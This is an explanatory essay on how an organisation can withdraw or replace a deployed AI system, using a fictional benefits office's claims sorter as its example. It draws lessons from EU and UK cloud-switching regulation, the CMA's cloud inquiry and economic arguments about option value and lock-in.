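# Reversibility of AI Deployment: What Cloud Switching Regulation Shows About Withdrawing or Replacing an AI System

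## What does it mean to reverse an AI deployment, and why compare it with leaving a cloud provider?

An AI deployment is reversible if the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work, can in practice withdraw or replace it without an unacceptable loss of time, money or function. The deployer is distinct from the provider, which supplies the system. A ministry may be content with its system for years and then learn that the provider is about to discontinue it, or that it has been making a kind of error nobody looked for. The ministry's options will then depend largely on much earlier decisions, such as which staff it kept and which contracts it signed.

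Organisations have used AI systems at scale for only a few years, so there is only a short record of how they stop using them. Cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet, has a longer record, and competition regulators have spent years asking why customers so rarely leave their providers.

### A benefits office and its claims sorter

The example throughout is an imaginary benefits office that receives 4,000 claims a week, each a form with scanned letters attached. Clerks used to read the forms and sort them into three piles: pay, ask for more papers, or send to a specialist. Now a program sends the text of each claim to a large language model, the model returns the name of a pile, and an officer then makes the decision.

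The office uses a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers and is available to customers over the internet. It buys access through the same cloud provider that stores its files, but a separate company, the developer, trained the model. The office could instead have chosen an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

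An auditor finds that the model has been missorting claims written in halting English. People in the office talk about "switching it off", but they mean several different things by it.

Stopping the system is the quickest option. An administrator can disable the connection in a few minutes, after which no more claims go to the model. This is withdrawal, which means ending a system's use or supply. Nothing replaces the system, so somebody has to sort 4,000 claims a week by hand.

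If an update introduced the fault, the office may prefer to return to an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. The office can, on its own, restore last month's wording of the instructions that its program sends with each claim. But it can use an earlier version of a hosted model only as long as the developer and the cloud provider keep offering it. If it had downloaded an open-weight model, it could keep the old copy on a disk.

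Replacement means substituting another system or a human process for the old one. The office might buy a rival model or bring back its clerks. Either way, it first has to test the new arrangement on old claims and find out which officers had quietly learned to correct the old sorter's recurring mistakes.

A recall reaches every customer. The developer finds that the fault affects all of them and ends supply everywhere. For a hosted model this is technically simple, because every customer calls machines that the provider controls, and it is also abrupt, because they all go looking for a substitute in the same week. With an open-weight model nobody can fetch back the copies that people have already downloaded. (The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, gives "withdrawal" and "recall" narrower legal meanings.)

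None of these steps corrects the claims that the model has already missorted. To correct them, the office must search its old files, which it can do only if it kept a log of the model's outputs.

It also matters who starts the process, because whoever starts it usually sets the date. When the office decides to leave, it can pick a quiet month and run the old and new sorters side by side until it trusts the new one. When the provider retires the model or goes bankrupt, the office has to follow someone else's timetable, with whatever notice its contract secures. A regulator or court may order the system off at once, which could rule out running the two sorters in parallel.

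### Nominal and real exit

The office's contract allows it to leave at two months' notice. A clerk sorts about 40 claims a day, or 200 a week, so the 4,000 claims that arrive each week once took 20 clerks. The office kept five. If it leaves when the notice runs out, those five will clear 1,000 claims a week and 3,000 will pile up. If buying, testing and approving a new model takes twelve weeks longer than the notice period, 36,000 claims will be waiting when the model is ready, many of them from people who cannot pay their rent.

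The office had a nominal exit, meaning a right to leave that exists in law or contract but that the customer cannot use in practice. A customer has a real exit if it can leave in the time available, at a bearable cost, while the work continues. If the office had had 20 clerks on call, or a second model already tested, the same notice clause would have given it a real exit. The wording of a contract therefore does little by itself to determine whether an exit is real.

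How fully an organization can withdraw or replace an AI system varies, and how much delay or expense it can tolerate depends on what the system is used for. A music service could probably tolerate a month of poor recommendations.

### What cloud customers buy, and what holds them

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, defines cloud services in its *Summary of final decision* (2025) as shared computing resources that customers can use on demand without having to own the hardware and software. The industry classifies these services by how much of the work the provider does.

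Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) supplies raw computing: processing, storage and networks. According to the cloud vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023), an IaaS customer does not manage the underlying machines but does control the operating systems and applications that run on them. Platform as a service (PaaS) supplies tools for building and running applications, and software as a service (SaaS) supplies finished ones. The benefits office uses all three. Its scanned letters sit in rented storage (IaaS), the program that calls the model runs on a platform (PaaS), and its staff email is SaaS. The hosted model is harder to classify. It resembles PaaS when sold as a component for the office's own program, but it would be SaaS inside a ready-made claims-sorting product.

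A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost more than staying, even if the supplier is worse or more expensive than its rivals. If a rival model would save an office £60,000 over the next few years, but moving to it would cost £90,000 in staff time, testing and a month of paying for both, a sensible manager would keep the current one. The £90,000 is the switching cost, which covers everything a customer spends or loses by changing supplier, including disruption.

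One part of that cost is the egress fee, a listed charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. *Cloud Egress, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives a first paid tier of US$0.090 per gigabyte for data leaving Virginia and US$0.120 for Singapore, while moving data in is free. If the office holds 50 terabytes of scans, moving them out at the Virginia rate costs about $4,500. Egress fees would hardly affect its use of the model, because the text it sends is much smaller. At 50 kilobytes a claim, a week's work comes to 200 megabytes, which would cost less than two cents to move out.

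Some customers use two or more cloud providers at the same time, an arrangement called multi-cloud, to avoid depending on a single supplier. The office could leave its files where they are and call a model from a rival cloud. It would then have a second supplier if the first failed, but it would have to make the two work together itself, a job that ISO/IEC expressly assign to the customer. It would also pay for traffic between the clouds for as long as the arrangement lasted, whereas a customer that leaves for good moves its archive once.

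How much work that takes depends on interoperability, the ability of services from different providers to work together or exchange data. The ISO/IEC vocabulary divides interoperability into layers, including syntactic interoperability, which means that each system can read the other's formats, and behavioural interoperability, which means that the exchange produces the expected result. The difference matters to the office because a rival model may accept the same text and return one of the same three pile names, so that the program runs without errors, but still put every fifth disability claim in a different pile.

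### "Reversibility" as a contract term

Reversibility already has a narrower meaning in computing contracts. The reference architecture that ISO/IEC (2014) issued jointly with the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is included in the ITU's compendium *Cloud computing*. It defines reversibility as the process by which customers retrieve their data and application artefacts (roughly, the pieces of their own software), after which the provider deletes its copies within an agreed period. The provider must also delete any data derived from the customer's use that the contract specifies. It keeps backups until the customer confirms that it has everything, in case the exit goes wrong part-way. The same steps bind any other cloud companies the provider relies on.

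The benefits office could meet this definition in full and still have nobody to sort the claims, because the definition requires only that the office has its files and the provider keeps none.

French IT contracts commonly contain a *clause de réversibilité*, which governs the handover at the end of the contract. Derriennic's *Clause de réversibilité dans les contrats IT* (2022), a law firm's checklist, covers practical questions such as whether documentation will be enough or the new team needs training, and whether the outgoing supplier will agree to work for a time alongside a direct competitor. It also covers what happens to cooperation if the contract ends in a dispute, and whether the parties can fix or cap the price of help in advance.

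An exit plan is a written answer to such questions. It describes how to leave a supplier, including after the supplier suddenly fails, and ideally has been tested. Customers do not always get one. The French hosting terms in Law Insider's *Conditions generales de prestations de service* describe an optional "plan de réversibilité" that sets out the contractual, financial and technical steps of leaving.

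### The EU Data Act and the UK investigations

The European Union's Data Act includes a chapter on switching between "data processing services", its term for cloud services. It covers any provider that serves customers in the Union, wherever the provider is based. The Act entered into force on 11 January 2024, and most of it has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Penningtons' *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. From 12 January 2027 it bans "switching charges", which are any charges a provider makes for the switching process, including egress fees. Until then, providers may still pass on their direct costs.

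The Data Act's definitions limit what the benefits office could ask for. Switching charges do not include early termination penalties, so an office that signed a three-year contract to get a discount may still have to pay to leave after one year. Exportable data, the data that a customer may take away, covers the service's inputs and outputs but excludes the provider's intellectual property and trade secrets. The office would get its claims and the pile names, but not the model. A copy of the model that the developer had adjusted on the office's own past decisions is harder to classify, because the office's data shaped it but the developer would probably call it a trade secret. Functional equivalence is the aim that a customer who moves to the same kind of service gets a "materially comparable outcome in response to the same input". Only IaaS providers have a duty to help with that, so it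 would cover the office's rented storage but probably not its claims sorter.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, began the British inquiries in 2022, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. It referred the market to the CMA in October 2023 over the objections of Amazon and Microsoft, according to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*. The CMA inquiry concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. It recommended that the authority's board consider giving both companies strategic market status (SMS), which lets the regulator impose binding conduct rules on a firm. In March 2026, the board chose to rely on voluntary steps by the two firms on cloud and use its formal powers on Microsoft's business software instead, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software*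 (2026). After a progress check in October, the regulator said both firms had more to do and did not rule out a full cloud investigation, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*.

### Why start with cloud

Many AI systems are cloud services. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to AI models, some through partnerships with the developers. In 2025 the CMA found that their revenue from these sales was rising but still a small part of their business. An office that buys a model this way has a cloud contract, and cloud rules may well apply to it directly. The Data Act covers services that provide on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources, and a hosted model plausibly fits that definition.

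Regulators have also examined the cloud market in a way nobody has yet examined AI. The CMA's inquiry took nearly two years and drew on evidence from both customers and providers. Since then, Amazon and Microsoft have dropped egress fees for UK customers who switch, but several technical obstacles remain, which makes it possible to study how removing one obstacle affects switching while others stay in place. The CMA is now investigating in more detail. *Business software and cloud services* (2026) announces a call for evidence, opened on 19 November, on how developers use login and access controls and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines.

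The comparison with cloud switching is weaker when the office replaces its sorter. A stored file stays the same when it moves to a new provider, but two models may sort the same claim differently, and moving the office's data does not make the second model sort claims as the first did. The timing also differs. The Data Act allows a customer up to 30 days to move, which a provider can extend to seven months if it shows that a faster move is technically unfeasible, and the old service must keep running throughout. This is a sensible protection for storage, but it does not help an office that is leaving because its sorter handles claims unfairly, since that office needs to stop using the system.

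## Is keeping a deployment reversible worth what it costs?

A benefits office that wants to be able to withdraw or replace its AI claims sorter has to pay for that option while the sorter is still working well. It could keep 20 clerks on the payroll or test a second model every few months, but in most weeks it would see no benefit from the spending. The best-known arguments for paying anyway come from a scholar of technology and a group of economists writing about wild land.

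### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everybody could see it, decades later, changing course had become very hard.

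Changing a technology becomes hard because other things grow up around it and have to change too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. A claims sorter could become entrenched within a year or so, as officers plan their day around its three piles, managers drop form questions that only the clerks needed, and the clerks find other jobs.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help much. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then remove its costs at little expense. His examples of decisions that are hard to correct included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. These take years to build, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. That may bring economies of scale if the decision was right, but it makes a wrong decision slow and expensive to correct.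 He also admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) makes a similar argument about groups of AI agents, programs that act with some independence and work together. The mechanisms that make such a group competent can stop controlling it, so its designers have to preserve the ability to intervene, or pass that ability on, as the dependencies between the parts change. For example, if a group of agents runs deliveries, every update should leave an authorised way to stop dispatches into a closed region, and reopening the region should require new authorisation.

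### What the option is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) made a related argument with arithmetic in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered development that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. If the owner will learn more about the consequences by waiting, building today gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Claude Henry developed the same idea in the same year. The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

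The same reasoning applies to an office that deploys a system now and keeps the ability to undo it. Suppose the sorter gains the office 10 this year, in whatever unit of money it likes. Next year there is a probability of 0.7 that it gains 10 again, and a probability of 0.3 that it proves harmful and costs 40 if the office keeps it. Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results gives the expected value. If the office cannot undo the deployment, that is:

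10 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = 5

If it can undo it at a cost of 5, the sum becomes:

10 + (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 5) = 15.5

Reversibility is therefore worth 10.5, and the office should be willing to spend up to that much on staying ready to leave.

The figure is sensitive to three things, the first of which is the exit cost, E. The expected value is 17 − 0.3E, so it falls back to 5 when E reaches 40. At that point the office loses as much by leaving as by keeping a harmful system, so its right to leave is nominal and worth nothing, even though the contract has not changed.

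The probability of harm matters just as much. If it is 0.05 instead of 0.3, reversibility is worth only 1.75, and an expensive fallback would be a waste of money. Somebody also has to notice the failure in time to act. If the probability of that is *d*, and the probability of harm is again 0.3, reversibility is worth 10.5*d*. For an office whose auditors would catch the missorting half the time, that is 5.25, however many clerks it keeps on call.

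The value of an exit is the probability of harm, times the probability of noticing it in time, times the amount by which keeping the harmful system costs more than leaving it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper mainly about robots, treats every upgrade as a step that operators can reverse, and lists five ways the safeguards may fail. Two of them fit this formula, since blind spots in monitoring lower the probability of noticing and an unavailable rollback raises the cost of leaving.

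### Waiting, or finding out by doing

The office could also wait a year. If other offices try the sorter first and publish the results, the office gives up this year's gain of 10 and adopts the sorter next year only if it has proved harmless. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, more than the 5 from an irreversible deployment today.

An irreversible action can still be the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value*, quoting the 1974 paper, that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs in the usual way. If the probability of harm in the example is 0.2, deploying at once with no way back is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8. The earlier figure of 10.5 is also not quite right for an office that can wait, because a reversible deployment gains it 8.5 compared with waiting.

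A harder question is whether waiting brings any new information. Fisher and Hanemann separate "independent learning", where the information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead, from "dependent learning", where only going ahead produces it. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land, but an oil company has to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is commercial oil there. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows, with the release of genetically modified organisms as its example, that the argument for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information. If the office learned nothing in a year of waiting, the sorter's expected value would still be 7 − 12 = −5, so the office would never adopt it and waiting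 would be worth zero.

The two traditions differ slightly here. Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge comes with time. Collingridge's dilemma implies that much of it comes with use, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* states explicitly that the effects of a new technology typically become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. AI systems probably fall in between. The benefits office could have found the trouble with halting English by testing on old claims, but it could hardly have learned beforehand how officers would behave after six months of trusting the piles.

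When a fault will show up only in use, advice to wait doesn't help much. Reversibility then becomes more valuable, because the office can learn from using the model without committing to it. The office might learn most of what it wants to know by sending the model one claim in twenty while clerks read the same claims.

### Duplicate systems and plainer tools

Staying ready to leave costs money and can reduce performance. An office that wants to move easily may avoid a supplier's special features and settle for a plainer tool. Suppose the plainer tool gains 8 a year instead of 10. The expected values over the two years are then as follows.

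| Arrangement | Probability of harm 0.3 | Probability of harm 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, no way back | 5 | 17.5 |
| Better tool, exit costs 5 | 15.5 | 19.25 |
| Plainer tool, exit costs 5 | 12.1 | 15.35 |

When harm is fairly likely, the plainer tool that the office can withdraw or replace is worth more than twice as much as the better tool that it can't. The office would gain more from the better tool when harm is unlikely, even though it couldn't switch later.

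Croy's main criticism of Collingridge is that if nobody can predict the effects of a young technology, nobody can say how much it is worth spending on the ability to correct them. In 1908, estimating the cost of monitoring air pollution was as impossible as foreseeing the pollution. Croy grants that mistakes will certainly occur, but they may be rare or trivial, and a developer cannot spend its whole budget on catching them. When a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be just as reasonable. Croy proposes only that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct.

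Croy seems right that the calculation requires a prediction. But complete ignorance is unusual, as Croy also argues; the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. A benefits office faces a forecast more like the one for the electric car, because it knows how often its clerks used to make mistakes and what a wrongly refused claim does to a family. It may be unsure whether the probability of harm is 0.1 or 0.3, but it can tell that a claims sorter is riskier than a tool that suggests wording for emails.

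*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) holds that the actions of autonomous systems should remain reversible, but a harmless drafting assistant does not need the same controls as an agent that is allowed to alter records. An office might sensibly spend nothing on a fallback for its email drafting tool.

### Commitment and investment

A supplier is unlikely to build something specifically for a customer who may leave next month. Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) compares a general-purpose technology with a special-purpose one, which serves steady demand more efficiently but requires investments that lose value if the deal ends early. The supplier of the special-purpose version therefore wants protection, such as a penalty for early termination, an agreed way of settling disputes (for example, arbitration), or a wider relationship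 in which each side buys from the other. Without protection, the supplier charges more to cover the risk, or the parties use the general-purpose version instead. In Williamson's view, a customer should not expect a low price without offering a safeguard.

If the office wants the developer to adjust a model using the office's past decisions, but insists on the right to leave at two months' notice, it will probably pay more or get the ordinary model. The office may also invest less itself, because staff who expect the system to be withdrawn soon have little reason to learn how it works.

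Lock-in is not always a bad bargain either. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a review of the economics of switching costs, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) warn against concluding that a market has a competition problem merely because its customers cannot easily leave. Suppliers that expect to profit from customers later may compete fiercely to win them at the start. In the simplest models, these early bargains make up for the high prices later, but Farrell and Klemperer do not think real markets usually work so well. They find that switching costs are, on balance, more likely to raise prices than to lower them, and more likely to reduce efficiency than to increase it. They also consider the complaint that lowering switching costs after a supplier has invested confiscates its return. They accept that some may find this objectionable, but fear of it seems unlikely to do economic harm in the long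 run.

Williamson's example of a remote mining town suggests how to keep the investment without trapping the customer. Before cars, a miner who built a house there risked losing it along with his job. Williamson prefers that the company own the houses and rent them out on long leases that bind the company but let the worker leave easily. The office could likewise pay a provider somewhat more to promise three years' supply of a particular model version while the office stays free to leave.

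Mobile homes later eased the miners' problem, because workers could take their homes with them. The office can also make part of its investment portable. A file of old claims, each marked with the correct pile, is useful with any supplier's model.

### Careless starts and sudden stops

People who believe they can always undo a deployment may be less careful with it. This is serious because some damage can't be repaired by any exit, and the worked example leaves that damage out. Suppose claimants lose 20 before anybody notices that a sorter is harmful. A careful office with an exit still produces an overall expected gain of 15.5 − (0.3 × 20) = 9.5. If the office instead relies on its exit, skips the tests and doubles the probability of harm to 0.6, its own expected gain is 11, but the total including claimants' losses is 11 − (0.6 × 20) = −1.

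An exit is therefore no substitute for testing before launch, and since the office does not bear the claimants' losses, an outsider may have to insist on the tests. The two precautions support each other, because the office can reuse the old claims from its pre-launch tests to check whether the sorter has got worse and whether a replacement is any better. It is also doubtful that removing the exit would make the office careful. It might test harder at the start, but it would then have a strong motive to ignore bad news about a system it could not leave.

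Stopping can also do harm. The backlog after an unprepared exit may be worse for a claimant behind with the rent than a sorter that is sometimes wrong. In the example, a badly prepared exit can cost more than the 40 that the office would lose by staying.

An organisation should prepare in advance to withdraw an AI system and be selective about which of its work to stop. If a fifth of the 4,000 claims an office receives each week are in limited English, it could take only those 800 away from the model, and its remaining clerks would be able to handle them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a halt as a decision that needs governing. The body responsible for the system, not the developer, should own the condition that triggers a halt. The halt should preserve the state of the work and leave a record of when and why it happened, because someone will have to explain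 it to the people whose cases it interrupted.

### Competition and safety

The CMA examined cloud switching as a competition regulator, and customers' ability to leave can matter more for competition than whether they do. Farrell and Klemperer note that the threat of losing customers may restrain a supplier even if none of them leave. They cite a study of American toll-free numbers, which found that the largest firm cut its prices substantially once customers could keep their numbers when they changed supplier. Those cuts could also benefit customers who never switched.

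For safety, a deployer must actually stop using a harmful system, because the option to leave does nothing for people whose claims were already missorted. The people who need the exit may not be the customers, either. Claimants did not choose the system that sorts their claims and cannot take their business elsewhere. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the ability to correct AI systems, and shut them down where necessary, a condition of legitimate authority over them. This includes institutions with the power to compel changes, and the test is whether the people affected can challenge and override decisions in practice.

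*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes one such power. An AI system would operate under a certificate that could lapse after a serious incident, or if the evidence behind the certificate proved wrong, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators revised their thresholds. The paper compares this arrangement with those for aircraft and medicines, and does not consider price.

The two goals often require the same things, such as portable data, fair notice and help with the move. They differ when every available substitute has the same flaw. For example, several developers might train their models on much the same text, and all the models might sort text in halting English badly. The office could then change supplier in an afternoon, and a competition regulator would have little to object to, but the claimants would be no better off. If the office pays 5 to move and the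 new model does the same 40 of damage, the expected value of the deployment is 17 − (0.3 × 45) = 3.5, which is worse than having no exit.

Competition may even contribute to this situation. Genus and Stirling point to a neglected part of Collingridge's argument, that rivalry can narrow the range of options when firms all compete to refine one approach and stop exploring others. Collingridge's remedy was to keep different technical options available so that society does not come to rely on any one.

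For the benefits office, the different option is probably to have clerks read the letters. If going back to clerks costs 25, because the office has to rehire and retrain them, the expected value of the deployment is 17 − (0.3 × 25) = 9.5. That is well below the 15.5 expected with a sound rival model to switch to, but nearly twice the value of a deployment that can't be reversed, provided that the clerks read halting English better than the model.

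## Why do so few customers leave their cloud provider?

The costs of leaving in the benefits office example were hypothetical. There is evidence of real ones for cloud services, because two British regulators, one after the other, spent almost three years between them investigating why customers stay.

### The two investigations

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began studying the cloud market in October 2022. A year later, its *Cloud services market study* (2023) estimated that the British market for IaaS and PaaS was worth £7.0 billion to £7.5 billion and growing by 35% to 40% a year. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, whose cloud is called Azure, together took 70% to 80% of the revenue.

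Ofcom found that providers competed mainly for customers who were moving to the cloud for the first time. Providers offered these customers technical help with the move and gave larger ones discounts for committing to spend a set amount. Once a customer had chosen a provider, it tended to put new applications there too, and its bargaining position weakened. Ofcom suspected that egress fees, technical differences between clouds and the structure of the discounts were making it harder to leave.

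After Ofcom referred the market to the CMA, a group of four panel members ran the second inquiry. They demanded data and internal documents from the cloud companies and held hearings with AWS, Microsoft and Google. They also questioned customers directly and had the research firm Jigsaw interview customers. The internal documents are useful because companies usually write them for their own purposes before any regulator asks. The CMA redacted many figures in its published reports to protect business secrets, so outsiders can follow its reasoning more easily than they can check its numbers.

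In its final decision of 31 July 2025, the CMA put AWS and Microsoft at 30% to 40% each of IaaS revenue in 2024. These shares cover Britain and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), while Ofcom's figure covers Britain alone and includes PaaS, so they can't be compared to find a trend. In PaaS, Microsoft had 20% to 30% and AWS 10% to 20%. Google was third in both markets, with 5% to 10% of each.

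Less than 1% of customers switch provider each year. If 1% left every year, about 90% of today's customers would still be with the same provider in ten years. Using several clouds is more common than switching, but few small and medium-sized firms do it, and the large firms that do generally keep most of their spending with one provider.

Microsoft's share of IaaS has grown since 2020 and AWS's has fallen, even though so few customers switch providers. Most of that shift probably came from new spending, since British customers' spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30% a year over the same period.

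### What makes leaving expensive

Every large cloud offers storage, databases and a way to control who can log in, but each provider has built these differently. A program written for one cloud contains instructions that work only on that cloud. To move it, engineers have to rewrite those instructions, convert the data and test everything again. The CMA found that the differences also make it hard for customers to compare services, so some probably never work out what a move would cost.

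How much a customer has to rewrite depends on which services it has used. According to Ofcom, customers who take a few basic products, such as plain computing and storage, may be able to switch fairly easily. Switching is hardest for firms with many applications that are tightly integrated with the provider's proprietary services. Some customers reduce the rewriting by using containers (packages that hold a program and the other software it needs to run) or open-source tools that work on any cloud. The benefits office could copy its scanned letters to another provider without much trouble, but the program that sends claims to the model would be harder to move because it relies on the old cloud for its login rules, monitoring and connection to the model.

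Some of these differences come from innovation, which Ofcom accepted benefits customers, but it was less convinced that others were justified. AWS and Microsoft sometimes delayed or denied competing services access to infrastructure features that their own services could use. Providers' tools for security, monitoring and billing may also differ more than they need to.

Staff skills raise the cost further. Only part of what an engineer learns in five years on Azure is useful on AWS, so a customer that moves must retrain its staff or hire new ones while keeping the old system running. Jigsaw's interviewees said that after moving, they needed a long time to get used to the new cloud before they could run it efficiently.

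Delay between clouds, or latency, affects customers who are leaving a provider as well as those who want to use two permanently. Most large moves happen in stages, and halfway through, a program may be in the new cloud while its database is still in the old one. Suppose a program reads 200 records to process one claim. If each read takes one millisecond inside a single cloud, the reads take a fifth of a second. If each takes ten milliseconds between two clouds, they take two seconds, which an officer waiting at a screen will notice. Providers can shorten the delay by connecting their data centres directly, but Ofcom found relatively little use of this.

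Egress fees matter most to customers that store a lot of data and spend little on anything else. A fee of $4,500, about what the benefits office would pay to move its scans, is four and a half months' spending for a customer billed $1,000 a month, but less than one day's spending for a customer billed $200,000 a month. Ofcom found that AWS, Microsoft and Google charged roughly five to ten times as much as some smaller rivals, such as OVHcloud and Oracle, and that fees at this level were unlikely to be necessary to cover costs. A customer moving in stages may also pay more than once for the same data, because the two clouds exchange it while both are in use. The CMA pointed out that the fee also affects suppliers, because a provider trying to win a rival's customer has to make an offer good enough to cover it, which makes the attempt less attractive. Since 2024, AWS, Microsoft and Google have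 waived the fee for customers that leave entirely, but not for those that keep using two clouds.

### Microsoft's software licences

Many organisations run Microsoft software that they cannot or will not give up, including Windows Server, the database program SQL Server and Microsoft's office applications. They can run some of it on AWS or Google, but those companies then have to buy it from Microsoft, their competitor. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for some products than it charged some of its own cloud customers.

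Suppose Microsoft sells a database licence to an Azure customer for £100 and charges AWS £110 for the same licence. Even if AWS adds no markup, its customer pays £10 more than on Azure unless AWS cuts its computing charge by £10. The customer would face that £10 difference for as long as it used the software, whereas it pays to rewrite a program only once. In most cases, customers also cannot use Microsoft licences they already own on AWS or Google, and Microsoft does not make some products available to those clouds at all.

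Customers run some of these products far more on Azure than on the other two clouds, and the CMA attributed at least part of the gap to the licensing terms. Its estimates of AWS's and Google's profit margins on services that include the software were consistent with "partial foreclosure", meaning that rivals can still compete but at a disadvantage. The CMA acknowledged that margins alone are not conclusive, but it concluded that the licensing practices reduce competition.

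This barrier mainly affects customers leaving Azure, since a customer that depends on Microsoft software would lose money by moving away and might save money by moving to it. An organisation that buys an AI assistant from its office software supplier could end up in a similar position if the assistant cost more or did less elsewhere.

### Discounts and credits

The CMA did not object to committed spend agreements, although they help keep customers where they are and Ofcom had worried about them. In these agreements, a customer promises to spend a set amount with one provider in return for a percentage discount, which grows with the amount spent.

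Suppose a firm buys services with a list price of £10 million a year from one provider and pays £9 million after a 10% discount. A rival offers to take over £2 million worth of the work. The discount on the remaining £8 million would fall to 8%, so the firm would still pay its first provider £7.36 million. To save the firm money, the rival must charge less than £1.64 million for work with a list price of £2 million, a discount of more than 18%. Almost half of that discount only makes up for the smaller discount on the remaining £8 million.

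The CMA accepted that these agreements are widespread and can influence where customers place their work. However, it found that they do not harm competition in their current form, because other providers can match them and still make a profit. It also found no current harm from cloud credits, which are free allowances that providers give to customers, although smaller providers may be unable to match those from Microsoft, AWS and Google. It warned that credits could become harmful if they became more valuable or wider in scope.

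These findings were about competition. A firm deciding whether it can afford to leave still has to count the discount it would lose, even though the regulator does not object to the discount.

### How long it takes to leave

Nine customers told the regulators, or showed them in documents, how long switching takes. Five of the accounts in the CMA's *Appendix N* give something close to a figure:

| Customer | Time to switch | Basis |
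|---|---|---|
| Large supermarket | More than a month for the simplest applications, over a year for the most complex | Estimate |
| Financial institution | 12 months, with about 1,000 employees tied up | Estimate |
| Company moving a US business from Azure to AWS | March 2023 to September 2024 | Schedule in its internal documents |
| Customer interviewed by Jigsaw | About three months of work, against an expected one | Completed move |
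| Another customer interviewed by Jigsaw | About four months, longer than expected | Completed move |

The financial institution's estimate is by far the highest. If 1,000 employees worked on the move full time for a year, and each cost the firm £80,000, staff alone would cost £80 million. A rival that charged 5% less would have to supply £1.6 billion worth of services before the savings covered that. Over five years, that is £320 million a year, and few organisations have a cloud budget that large. Another customer told the CMA that migration is so complex and slow that it could not be sure of a positive return within a few years, which discouraged it from starting.

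A few of these accounts deserve some caution. The estimates come from customers who have not switched, and customers who want a regulator to act have some reason to describe their situation as difficult. Amazon thought the problem was overstated and cited two quick migrations, one by the betting company FanDuel, which moved live video channels from another supplier, and one by UFE Mongolia. The CMA set both aside because FanDuel's case concerned a specialised type of service and UFE Mongolia had moved from its own machines rather than another cloud.

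Both completed moves took longer than the customer had expected, which suggests that estimates can also be too low. These moves are the nearest thing in the evidence to a real exit, and they were much shorter than the estimates from the supermarket and the financial institution. Size probably explains much of the difference. Jigsaw reported that a start-up could switch in a few weeks, while an established or complex business might need months or years. Customers with simple systems are more likely to attempt a move, so completed exits are likely to be easier than the ones that others put off. The completed moves are therefore weak evidence of how long the financial institution would need.

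They also do not show what leaving costs, because the CMA gives no price for either one. Three months' work costs £20,000 for one engineer on £80,000 a year and £200,000 for a team of ten, not counting any disruption or the period of paying for two clouds.

A bank told Ofcom that it would wind down one cloud gradually as it moved to another, because a sudden switch would probably carry significant operational risk. That is sensible when the customer chooses the date, but if a provider failed or a court ordered a service shut down, the bank would have to switch suddenly anyway. Even the EU Data Act's extended seven-month period is shorter than the financial institution's estimate and less than half the 18 months in the American schedule.

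Adding a second cloud can also be slow. Google told the CMA that one large customer had needed two to three years to set up an older Microsoft-based system across several clouds. An organisation that wants a second provider in case the first one fails would have to start long before any sign of trouble.

British procurement policy requires public bodies to use competitive tendering, which gives them regular chances to change provider. AWS and Microsoft still appear to be the largest providers to the public sector, as they are in the market as a whole. The benefits office can choose another cloud when it runs a tender, but it would still have to pay to rewrite the claims program, so a new bidder has to be cheap enough to offset that cost.

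### Are the customers simply satisfied?

A switching rate below 1% might mean that customers are happy with their provider. Some evidence supports this view. Customers told the CMA that cloud providers give them quality and innovation, and some prices have fallen in recent years, although others have risen. Portuese (2025) made a similar argument in *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK*, after the CMA published its provisional findings. Portuese, an academic who also consults for the economics firm Compass Lexecon, suggested that Microsoft's strong position may reflect its ability to meet demand, and that tough rules could push investment to other countries. His paper is about market power and makes no claim about the switching rate, but the argument extends easily to it.

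Switching statistics do not distinguish satisfied customers from trapped ones. A customer that would lose money by moving will stay, and so will one that thinks its current provider is the best available. Many customers told the CMA that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweigh the benefits, but this could mean either that the costs are high or that the benefits are small.

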